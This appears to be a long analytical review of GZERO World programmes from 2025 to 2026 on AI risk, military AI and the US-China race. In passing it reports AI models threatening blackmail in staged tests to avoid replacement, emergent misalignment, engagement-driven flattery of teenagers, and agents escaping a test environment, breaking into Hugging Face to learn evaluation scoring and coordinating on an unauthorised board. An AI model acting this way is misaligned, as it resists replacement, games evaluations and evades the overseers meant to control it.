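| April 2026 | AI that a company would sooner keep than all its human software engineers | Even odds by mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Even odds before 2029 |
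| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |

The new forecast relies heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4 per cent, and they do not yet know why the model was wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes other forecasters who shortened their timelines, but they were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

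Still, the scenario's central mechanism looks much more plausible than it did when Bremmer interviewed Kokotajlo. Faster progress doesn't show that AI would turn out misaligned, but it does leave researchers less time to work on the problem. Lifland and his co-authors now want the whole industry to pause.

### Tristan Harris and the companies' incentives

Harris, a former ethicist at Google, put less weight on forecasts than on what companies gain by hurrying. The podcast edition, GZERO Media's *The risks of reckless AI rollout with Tristan Harris* (2025), came out on 25 October. GZERO Media (2025) posted the television episode on 27 October, and KPBS's *The Dangers of Unchecked AI* (2025) lists it for 30 October in San Diego. Some station websites date GZERO World's *The Dangers of Unchecked AI* (2025) to 26 December, but that was a repeat.

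Harris began by denying that AI is a tool. A hammer can do good or harm, he said, but AI is like a hammer that can invent better hammers, copy itself and make money. Bremmer objected that AI does not do these things autonomously. He said it is still a tool, responding to incentives given to it by people with business models. Harris picked up the point about incentives and dropped the question of whether AI is a tool.

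Harris said that ethics "gets thrown out the window relative to the incentive", which is to reach AGI first and own the world economy. Bremmer doubted that such a distant goal could drive companies worried about their next round of funding. Harris replied by describing a cycle in which every step benefits the company soon. An impressive model attracts users, and many users attract investment. The money buys chips and hires the best engineers, while the users supply training data, and all of this goes into the next model. This answers Bremmer well, because a company could follow the cycle without believing in AGI.

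The cycle also explains why Harris talked so much about children in a conversation about uncontrollable AI. A company that needs usage figures for its investors wants people to keep talking to its chatbot, so the chatbot flatters them and offers to do one more thing. He said this was already causing teenage suicides and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot reinforces a person's delusions.

In the podcast, Harris described three cases in which his organisation had given expert advice. One involved a 14-year-old in a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. Another involved a 16-year-old for whom, he said, ChatGPT went from "homework assistant to suicide assistant" in six months. Harris agreed with Bremmer that the companies did not want this to happen. Bremmer also asked why regulators demand tests of a new vaccine or food but not of a product that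 affects children's minds. Harris blamed the American doctrine of free speech and the habit of treating software like a toy. Days later, Character.AI announced that it would bar minors from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

When Bremmer mentioned that OpenAI had announced parental controls, Harris said a journalist had got past them in under five minutes. Harris wanted liability laws that would make AI companies pay for harm as other manufacturers do, limits on AI companions for children, and stronger protection for whistle-blowers. Liability laws are suited to cases where a chatbot injures an identifiable person, but they would do much less about the danger Kokotajlo described, because a court can only act after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale.

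Harris treated all these harms as signs that companies cannot control AI, but some are better evidence of this than others. A chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking may be doing what benefits its owner's business. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praising Hitler is better evidence because, as Harris said, Musk did not want that. Harris's strongest example was AI models that threatened to blackmail a company leader to avoid being replaced. They did so in staged tests with an invented company, which show that models can behave this way but not how often they would in ordinary use.

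Bremmer and Harris discussed American companies' claim that any restriction would give China the lead. Bremmer struggled to see why the countries were racing over something China was not deploying. Harris agreed that Chinese companies were putting AI into factories and medicine while American ones tried to build a "god in a box". He added that America had beaten China to social media and had been weakened by it, so the countries should compete to apply and govern the technology better. Both men overstated the contrast, since the Chinese company DeepSeek says its goal is AGI and Chinese companies also offer chatbots to the general public.

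Bremmer's bluntest objection was that a pause, or even a slowdown, "seems like an utterly impossible position to take". Harris replied that people confuse how hard a pause would be to achieve with whether they should support one, and that anyone who saw the evidence would want restraint. He also argued that AI's benefits cannot prevent a catastrophe that would destroy the world meant to enjoy them. This is a good reason to treat irreversible risks differently, but it is not evidence of how likely they are.

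Bremmer then offered to "make it easier" by asking whether Harris wanted restraint in how companies release AI to society, and not in industrial uses. Harris accepted this, and said the country needed narrow systems that raise output or keep its military level with others. The compromise is more practical, but it gives up much of Harris's case, because a company could keep its chatbot away from every child and still build the self-improving AI that he had called the real prize.

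### Geoffrey Hinton and the mother and baby

Hinton helped invent the methods behind today's AI. In GZERO World's *The Human Cost of AI* (2025), broadcast on 5 December, he said that AI was quite likely to become smarter than people within 20 years (Bremmer had thought he meant ten), and that there was then a significant chance it would take over.

When Bremmer spoke of programming AI to avoid harm, Hinton called this "misleading". Engineers write a program, but it only sets how a neural network adjusts the strengths of its connections as it learns from data. The network's behavior depends on the data, and the explanation for any one answer lies in about a trillion of these strengths. Hinton compared this to the way a physicist understands why a falling leaf flutters but cannot predict where it will land.

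The comparison explains how people can understand the principles of AI and still be surprised by its answers. But it is a little too comforting, because a physicist can be certain that the leaf will land somewhere near the tree, while nobody can yet set such limits on what a large model will do. The correction did not reach everyone at the programme. The notes to the podcast edition, GZERO World's *The human cost of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton*, still ask whether people could "program 'maternal instincts'" into AI.

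As an example of how training can go wrong, Hinton described an experiment in which researchers gave a finished chatbot a little more training, this time to give wrong answers to simple maths problems. He said the chatbot still knew its maths but had learned that giving wrong answers was acceptable, and it then gave them on other subjects too. He did not name the study, but his description fits research from 2025 on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave badly at one narrow task makes it behave badly elsewhere. If so little training can change a model's character, good examples might improve it just as broadly, but in this case the chatbot learned a lesson that its developers had not chosen.

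Hinton expected AI to disrupt jobs radically in perhaps five years, starting with call centres, paralegals and junior lawyers. He didn't think the technology was a bubble, but said investors might lose their money. He said they were counting on AI to replace workers while assuming everything else would carry on as normal. Bremmer had just told viewers that researchers had so far found little sign of AI causing mass unemployment. Hinton's record on such predictions is mixed. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but radiologists are still in demand.

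Hinton was more original on how people might live with AI that is smarter than they are. He said technology executives imagine superintelligence as a brilliant assistant that carries out their orders, but the assistant would soon realise that it did not need them. The only clear case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. She cannot bear its crying, and her hormones reward her for looking after it. He therefore argued that people should try to build AI that cares more about them than about itself.

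He thought such care would last even though a superintelligent AI could rewrite itself, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know their babies would suffer. But an AI with bad goals would have just as much reason to protect those goals, so developers would have to get the care right before the AI became powerful enough to resist correction. Kokotajlo had described this problem in May.

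The analogy is weakest on the question of how to make an AI care about people. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years because mothers who neglected their young left fewer descendants. AI training rewards behaviour, so an AI that imitates caring could earn the same reward as one that does care. Nobody has shown how to train an AI to care without risking imitation, and Hinton said only that people need to find out whether they can. A baby also has little control over its life, since its mother decides where it lives and what it eats. Unlike most babies, who grow up, people would stay dependent on the AI for good. Hinton accepted that we would no longer be "fully in control".

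When Bremmer asked what a takeover would look like, Hinton said AI would have so many ways to get rid of people that speculating was pointless. He said it would be better than people at deception, so they might not notice at first. Declining to guess a more intelligent opponent's moves is reasonable, but it left viewers with no steps to examine. *AI 2027* is more useful here because a critic can say which step seems wrong.

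Hinton was most hopeful about international cooperation. He said no government wants AI to take over, so if Chinese researchers found a way to prevent it, they would tell the Americans at once. He compared this to the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid nuclear war. Bremmer had told Harris that the two countries did not see the sense of arms control until 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, which suggests that a shared interest may not be enough without a scare. A government gives up little by sharing a finished safety technique, but it could lose its lead by slowing down long enough to find one, and Hinton did not explain why rivals would agree to that.

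## 2026: war, biological weapons and the US-China race

In 2026 the programme's AI episodes shifted from what AI might do on its own to how armies, terrorists and rival governments might use it. Outside the programme, Bremmer came to believe that AI development should slow down, though he doubted it would.

On 2 January 2026, some stations repeated the November interview with Andrew Ross Sorkin, who told GZERO World that the United States might avoid another 1929 but that it was "almost impossible" to avoid another 1999. He meant the dot-com bubble, which ruined many companies, though the internet survived. He said there was no way to make the sums behind the AI companies' spending add up. Nobody knew how much debt was involved, because much lending had moved from banks to private credit funds that disclose little. If his comparison holds, a crash would bankrupt some AI companies and delay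 but not remove the dangers other guests described.

### Project Maven

GZERO World's *AI Goes to War* (2026), broadcast on 8 May and repeated on 4 September, was about the American military's use of AI. Bremmer's guest was Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who had written a book about Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. In his monologue he said the Pentagon had publicly allocated at least $75 billion to AI since 2016. It was reportedly using AI to generate hundreds of possible strikes in Iran, rank them and assess whether they were legal. He also cited evidence that American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

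Maven started in 2017 with a much smaller job. Drones were recording so much video that analysts were looking at perhaps 4 per cent of it, and the Pentagon wanted software to pick out objects in the footage. The Pentagon gave this official account to its own staff too, but Manson found that the project's backers had wanted from the beginning to make AI central to how America fights wars, and saw Maven as a step toward autonomy.

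Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, led the project. As an intelligence officer in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he had been unable to get information to front-line troops who were about to face roadside bombs. Units logged attacks on paper, drew circles divided into slices on the wall to work out when the bombs went off, and compared the times with the phases of the moon. Manson pointed out that better record-keeping could solve much of this without AI.

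Cukor wanted to work with Google DeepMind but had to settle for Google Cloud, which one of Manson's sources called "Team B". Fei-Fei Li was Google Cloud's chief AI scientist when she spoke to Bremmer about human-centred AI in 2018. Google decided that year not to renew its Maven contract, after employees protested. Cukor also recruited Clarifai, a start-up whose software could recognise bridal veils and the tiers of a wedding cake because it had worked with a wedding blog.

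Many officers resisted, telling Cukor's team that they did not trust the software and had their own way of choosing targets. When the team asked for training data, some units showed them cupboards full of old footage that nobody knew how to convert.

The Maven Smart System now combines more than 179 data feeds. Computer vision identifies objects in images, and other software looks for places where the feeds overlap. Manson summarised targeting as "find, fix, finish", which means finding something, working out where it is and attacking it. Her sources said large language models were helping with the first two steps.

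Bremmer asked whether a human still gives the order to fire. Manson answered by describing a demonstration that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had given her. The corps had humans at six points in its decision-making cycle and used AI to remove them from three. Of the remaining three points, humans still made the decision at two (*in the loop*) and supervised at the third, where they could step in (*on the loop*).

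How much control this leaves depends on which two. An officer who approves every strike still depends on the earlier steps to determine which targets reach the screen and what the officer knows about them. A supervisor can stop a mistake only by noticing it in time. When Bremmer suggested that AI was increasingly making the decisions, Manson said the military would insist that commanders make them. But she added that the process was becoming so fast that operators might not see what a recommendation was based on. A commander could then be formally responsible for a choice he had no real chance to examine.

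Bremmer was sympathetic to the project's original purpose. He said it was "almost inconceivable" that the Pentagon would not use AI to sift intelligence when everyone was using it for everything else. This argument is persuasive for drone video, most of which nobody would otherwise have watched, but less so for choosing targets, which a trained person could do instead.

Manson's most surprising discovery was Whiplash, a programme to build robot jet skis that carry explosives and find their own targets. Weapons that need no radio link keep working when an enemy jams the signal. The planners had a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in mind. According to Manson, the CIA smuggled rudimentary versions to Ukraine, and one washed up in Turkey, which alarmed Pentagon officials. Navy budget documents showed that Whiplash was already in low-rate production.

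Jamming gives armies a reason to remove human control regardless of how good the software's judgement is. Kai-Fu Lee warned Bremmer in 2021 that autonomous weapons would be cheap and easy to build, but he was thinking mainly of terrorists.

### Whether AI spares civilians

Supporters of military AI told Manson that humans make mistakes in war all the time and that a machine cannot be worse. "We just don't know yet," she told Bremmer. Computer vision still regularly did worse than a human. Language models can produce false information, give users the answers they want and favour escalation, and the people using them may trust them too much. She said the military knew about all these problems but did not have sufficient fixes.

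Her best example came from Ukraine. When the United States began using AI to help Ukrainian forces in 2022, the software could not recognise tanks in snow, because its developers had trained it on pictures of the desert. Its success rate was around 30 per cent. The Americans collected satellite images and photographs of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, retrained the software overnight and gradually improved it.

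Manson told this story to explain why American officers think they are ahead of China, which has had no comparable chance to see its systems fail in combat. It also shows that an army may discover a weakness only after fighting begins. The figure has little bearing on civilians because it concerns tanks that the software overlooks, which lets targets escape. Civilians are killed when the software mistakes a bus for a tank, and Manson gave no rate for that error.

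Some advocates of AI warfare who had returned from the front in Ukraine admitted to her that "AI atrocities are possible in this new era". Part of her explanation was that if armies use machines to keep their own soldiers out of danger, more of the violence may fall on civilians, especially in cities. Governments may also find it easier to continue an unpopular war when few of their own soldiers are dying.

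Whether AI saves civilians also depends on how many strikes an army carries out, not just how accurate they are. Manson said AI was clearly letting the American military act much faster and on a broader scale. If AI halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but let an army carry out three times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes would rise by half.

She had often heard that the stakes would be lower in a naval war with China, because a weapon that misses at sea hits only water. That argument works for a miss in the open ocean, but it is weaker around Taiwan, where there are many merchant ships and software could mistake one for a warship.

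Bremmer had opened the programme by asking what guardrails existed. He and Manson discussed technical faults at length, but not any law or military rule that would limit the use of AI. Bremmer also warned that there was "little stopping such technology from being used here at home", and mentioned a $30 million contract for the software company Palantir to help the Department of Homeland Security find people to deport.

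Pope Leo XIV wanted much firmer limits. On 25 May he presented an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, that called for AI to be "disarmed". Merchant, Rennan and Nawaz reported in *Pope Leo warns AI should be disarmed in manifesto on potential dangers* that he urged major regulation to protect people against risks including war and economic upheaval. According to Cusimano Love's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026), he argued that citizens, governments and international organisations should not leave pivotal decisions to the technology elite. Bremmer had similarly warned Walter Isaacson in 2023 about governments and companies forgetting the average citizen. When GZERO Media announced the programme's ninth season that summer, it listed the "profound ethical choices" raised by AI among the season's subjects.

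### Bremmer on slowing down

Bremmer stated his position most clearly on 31 August, in GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026). He still believed in AI's potential but thought the near-total absence of governance was becoming untenable. He cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

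He called this an example of the "paperclip problem", in which an AI pursuing one goal does damage that nobody intended. The name comes from a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. METR investigated the break-in and published its findings in August. The agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the evaluators scored the test, which fits Bremmer's description quite well. But the thought experiment involves a single machine, while METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after communicating on an unauthorised message board.

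More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, along with Bill Gates, had urged the US government to slow development. "I'm increasingly convinced that they are right," Bremmer said. But he did not expect a slowdown, because he thought political leaders lacked expertise, companies would not regulate themselves and China showed no sign of pausing.

Bremmer had dismissed the idea of a pause or slowdown when he interviewed Tristan Harris ten months earlier. By August he was distinguishing, as Harris had, between whether a slowdown was desirable and whether it was achievable, and he was pessimistic only about achieving one.

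### Doom forecasts and biological weapons

Public alarm grew in September. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traced it to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and said that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development, and warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

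Bremmer responded three times in one week. On 14 September, in GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), he argued that the risks dominating the headlines might not be the ones worth worrying about. Two days later he published *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (2026), a column on the "doomsday rhetoric" whose headline added that the answer depends on who you ask and when.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later and then earlier again within a year. That is a reason to be wary of any single date, but forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and a shifting estimate does not mean the danger is small.

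Bremmer ranked the risks on 18 September in *Ian Explains*, a series of short videos. GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026) gives his view that AI "probably isn't going to end the world on its own". He thought the greater danger might come from people using AI to set off a disaster they could not then contain. Franzen similarly feared what some people would do to others with AI more than he feared extinction.

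This differs from Hubinger's view less than it seems to, because someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone also thinks it probably won't. The dispute is about how much weight to give an unlikely but permanent outcome, and saying "probably" doesn't settle that.

There is a good case for putting human misuse first, because terrorists and aggressive governments already exist and nobody has to predict what goals a future AI will have. But the Hugging Face break-in, which had helped persuade Bremmer that development should slow down, did not begin with a human who wanted to attack the company. The two dangers also need different precautions. A company can reduce misuse by controlling who has access to a model, but that doesn't stop a model from escaping from the company's own tests.

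Biological weapons are the clearest case of the danger Bremmer ranked first. He discussed them with Annie Jacobsen, an investigative journalist, in GZERO Media's *How AI could make the next global catastrophe easier* (2026), released on 20 September. They examined whether safeguards could keep up as AI makes advanced scientific knowledge easier to obtain and potentially lowers the barriers to such weapons. Jacobsen's new book, *Biological War: A Scenario*, imagines an attack with an engineered pathogen, according to PBS News' *Annie Jacobsen joins Geoff Bennett on 'Settle In'* (2026).

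The word "potentially" is important because, besides knowledge, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot cannot simply provide. Even so, making such weapons slightly easier to develop could matter a great deal if it allowed more people to do so, since a contagious disease could spread far beyond where it was released. This fits Zeynep Tufekci's 2023 argument that AI can be dangerous by making something cheaper, even if it is not smarter than people.

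### What winning the race would mean

Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, brought the programme back to its first AI subject, the contest with China. GZERO Media's *The high stakes of the global AI race* (2026), released on 15 November, covered the stakes of that contest and why democracies find it especially hard to control AI. The podcast edition, GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* (2026), discussed what winning would mean.

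The country that builds the most capable model may not win the race, because another might put AI to better use in factories or weapons. The American officers Manson described based their confidence largely on practice and combat experience, not on better models. If Kokotajlo is right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the first country to build one might gain nothing from it.

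GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* (2026) asked Buchanan whether America could win the AI race without endangering democracy. The deportation software that Bremmer had mentioned in May shows why people worry about this. A government can justify surveillance tools by pointing to a foreign rival and then use them on people at home.

In another clip, GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026), Buchanan explained why stronger regulation was urgently needed and why the race made it harder to slow down. Bremmer and Suleyman had written in 2023 that each government sees a pause as unilateral disarmament. Neither can easily see what is happening in the other's data centres, so each has little reason to trust a promise it can't check. A country with a clear lead could slow down to work on safety without falling behind. Eric Schmidt had urged America in 2022 to stay two generations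 ahead in chips, but a lead makes AI safer only if the leading country is willing to use it this way.

In February, Bremmer saw little basis for an agreement. He said in GZERO Media's *The US–China AI space has "Zero Trust"*, filmed at the Munich Security Conference, that there was "literally zero trust" between the US and China on AI. In August he said on *Quick Take* that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and GZERO Media (2026) quoted him as saying that further decoupling of the two economies was becoming more likely.

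Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September tested this pessimism. Shortly before the visit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that cooperation on its most dangerous risks might be possible. The outcome was limited. Axios reported that month that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents. Prescott (2026) wrote in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that people might remember the summit as a "fatal blunder" in which the two governments and the AI industry "chose ceremony over action".

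Prescott is right that neither government accepted a limit on what it could build. But an incident channel could be useful, because a government that sees an AI system attacking its networks needs a quick way to find out whether the other side ordered the attack. It would work only if a government were willing to admit it had lost control of a system. The channel is also much less than Hinton had expected, which was that the two countries would share safety research.

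On 16 November the Trump administration tightened its controls on chips, as Bremmer described two days later in *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* (2026). The new rule targets data centres outside China that supply large amounts of computing power remotely to Chinese companies, and requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It followed a scandal over the chip-maker Nvidia, which had sold advanced chips to firms suspected of passing them on to China.

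Bremmer thought the administration had designed the rule to close gaps without antagonising Beijing too much. He expected both Trump and the next president to find that balance hard to keep. His 2023 essay with Mustafa Suleyman had suggested monitoring chips and data centres as part of an arrangement between the US and China. Washington was now acting alone to keep China behind, rather than to slow both countries down.

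Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

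That promise might change little even if it were put in writing. Both a human on the loop and an officer who approves a target that software has found, located and ranked count as "involved", so the 18th Airborne Corps could probably keep the process it showed Manson and still comply. In *What the Trump-Xi-Putin meeting reveals about global power* (2026), Bremmer suggested that the Shenzhen meeting, which Vladimir Putin also attended, might matter more for what it revealed about the balance of power than for what it accomplished.
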